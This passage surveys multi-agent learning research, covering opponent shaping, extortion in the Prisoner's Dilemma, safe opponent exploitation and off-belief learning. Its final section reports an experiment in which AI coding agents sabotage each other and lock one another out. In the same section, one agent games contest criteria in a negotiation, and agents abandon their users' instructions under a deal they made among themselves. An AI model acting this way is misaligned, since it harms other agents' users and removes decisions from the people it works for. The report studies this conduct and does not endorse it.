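In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to discover a shaping rule instead of designing one by hand. The finished rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. When an agent using the rule (the shaper) played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, both cooperated about half the time at first. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. With the usual payoffs, this gives the shaper about 4.4 points per round and the learner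 about 0.6.

To check that this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the shaper using its final strategy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how the shaper's strategy changed over time, not on the final strategy alone. Two copies of the shaper cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

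However, shapers can do badly against other shapers. In chicken, where two drivers who swerve get 3 each, Lee and colleagues' shaper averaged only 1.52 across its opponents. Two of those opponents were shapers that kept going straight, and it mostly crashed into them because it did not swerve either.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Exploiting learners and cooperating with copies may be two results of the same process. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent was a small neural network that read the history of the game. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, which set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work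 out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against other learning agents, or when they knew from the start who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

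1. Playing against many different strategies teaches an agent to identify its partner and adapt to it within a single game.
2. This makes the agent vulnerable to *extortion*, in which a partner rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going while taking most of the gains. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the adaptive agent learned to extort it.
3. When two extorting agents train together, each pushes the other to cooperate more, within each game and from one game to the next.

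Extortion pushes agents away from defection, as an example with the usual payoffs shows. Suppose an extorting agent cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, 1/3 after it exploits its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. If the partner always defects, both soon get 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, the extorting agent cooperates in three quarters of the rounds, so it averages 3.5 per round and the partner averages 2.25. The partner therefore does better by cooperating, even though it gets less than the extorting agent.

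The extorting agent benefits from cooperating too, because an adaptive partner would respond to constant defection by defecting. If both agents adapt and both extort, each has a reason to cooperate more. An agent that cannot adapt during the game is safe from extortion, but its partner also gains nothing by rewarding it for cooperating.

The third step was less reliable with one of the two algorithms. Pairs of extorting agents moved toward cooperation, but some later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could produce cooperation between foundation models, which also adapt to what they read, but their experiments used only small networks and one game.

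### The cost of a wrong model

*StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response to an opponent model can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this risk for matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. Suppose the agent believes its opponent will show heads, and shows heads itself with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ is between 0 and 1. It earns λ on average if the belief is right and −λ if it is wrong. The best possible payoff is 1 in both cases, so the agent falls short by 1 − λ when it is right and by 1 + λ when it is wrong.

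These two shortfalls always add up to 2, and no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other. At λ = 0, the agent ignores its model and flips a coin, while at λ = 1 it relies entirely on the model and loses every round if the model is wrong.

In other games the trade-off can be much more favorable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, used a known method called a *restricted response*, in which the agent prepares for an opponent that follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays as well as it can. They tested it in Leduc hold'em, a version of poker with a six-card deck. Against one badly flawed opponent, setting this probability to 50% gave the agent 46% of the gain and 6% of the exploitability of a full best response.

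Li and Huang add a check before the agent uses a new strategy. The agent calculates how much the complete strategy could lose to a perfect opponent, and rejects the strategy if that loss exceeds a limit set by the user. The calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the limit.

A simpler method used the same model as Li and Huang's agent but chose at random between the equilibrium strategy and a full best response. It could lose 2.04 chips per hand to a perfect opponent, compared with 0.15 for their agent. Their agent also won 6.2 times as much as a cautious method that kept to the equilibrium until there was strong evidence of a weakness.

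The check requires a two-player zero-sum game small enough for the agent to calculate the worst case exactly. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a similar compromise for games in which the players' interests partly overlap, based on the agent's confidence in its prediction and the risk it is willing to take.

### Risking only what the agent has won

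An agent can also limit its losses over a whole series of rounds. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies a method that lets an agent risk only what it has already won above its security level. The method counts expected winnings, so a lucky draw doesn't increase the amount the agent may risk.

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies can also show a blank coin, in which case the agent wins whichever side it shows. The agent gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its security level is 0.5. The agent's model predicts that the opponent favors heads.

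| Round | Agent's strategy | Opponent shows | Agent's expected payoff | Winnings available to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Flip a coin | Blank | 1 | 0.5 |
| **2** | Show heads | Heads | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | Show heads | Tails | 0 | 0.5 |
| **4** | Show heads | Tails | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | Flip a coin | Tails | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent can't act on its model in the first round, because showing heads could earn 0.5 less than its security level. The opponent makes a mistake in that round, and the agent's gain from it covers what the agent could lose by taking risks later. The model then turns out to be unreliable, but after five rounds the agent has still earned 2.5 in expectation, exactly its security level.

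In ordinary matching pennies, a coin flip earns 0.5 against both heads and tails. The agent would never have winnings to risk, so it could never start, even against an opponent that always showed heads.

The exact security level is hard to calculate in large games such as full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, instead measure winnings relative to the worst-case payoff of the approximate equilibrium strategy the agent already has. This guarantee is weaker, but an agent can use it in practice.

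*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level is 1 and cooperating risks 1 point, so an agent with nothing to risk has to defect, and two such agents would defect forever. If each may risk 1 point at the start, both can cooperate in the first round and earn 3. Each then has 3 points to risk in the next round, so they can keep cooperating. Against a partner that always defects, an agent that starts with 1 point to risk loses 1 point in total, however long the game lasts.

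Roman and colleagues show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, since a partner can always defect when the agent cooperates. They also show that accepting a small initial risk can lead to nearly full cooperation in the long run. The rule doesn't protect the agent's winnings, so a partner could cooperate for 100 rounds and then exploit the agent until all of them were gone.

### Partners the agent has never met

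An agent with no record of its partner can avoid relying on guesses about what the partner's actions mean. Hu and colleagues developed *off-belief learning* for this purpose and tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints.

A player told that one of its cards is green knows the color for certain. Its team may also have a convention that players only point out the color of cards that are ready to play. Agents that train with copies of themselves develop many such conventions, which vary unpredictably between training runs. An agent from another run may therefore infer something else from the same hint, much as the two driving models differed on which side to pull over to.

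In off-belief learning, the agent interprets all past actions as though a random player had taken them, but assumes that everyone will play well from now on. A random player's hint still proves that a card is green, but it doesn't suggest that the card is ready to play. The agent therefore learns to give and use factual hints without any conventions. It scored 20.92 out of 25 when playing with copies of itself.

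Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning always produces the same strategy from the same starting assumption. Two developers who use it independently should therefore get compatible agents. They can also repeat the process, replacing the random player with the learned strategy, to add conventions one layer at a time. In Hanabi, this further improved cooperation between agents from separate training runs.

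A cognitive hierarchy starts from a random player too, but a level-1 player also expects its partner's future moves to be random. It doesn't expect the partner to use a hint, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to give one.

Off-belief learning applies to games in which all players share the same goal. It offers no protection against a partner that wants something else.

### Agents with conflicting tasks

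Mistakes about other agents' goals can start a conflict. Anthropic asked three agents built on the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

Each agent was just following its own instructions, but with every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up. In others, the agents agreed to a truce or were still fighting when time ran out.

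Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some episodes with the more capable models, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce.

Agents could reach truces once they recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They often apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in. Anthropic attributes the behavior of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeatedly failing to consider other agents' goals. It did not test the ability to consider those goals separately, so other differences between the models may also have contributed.

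An agent can also use its understanding of the others to gain an advantage in negotiations. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest for the best-performing version of the program. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favor its own language. It won, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement the agents had negotiated themselves. A principal who wants to make such decisions has to tell its agent to stop and ask.
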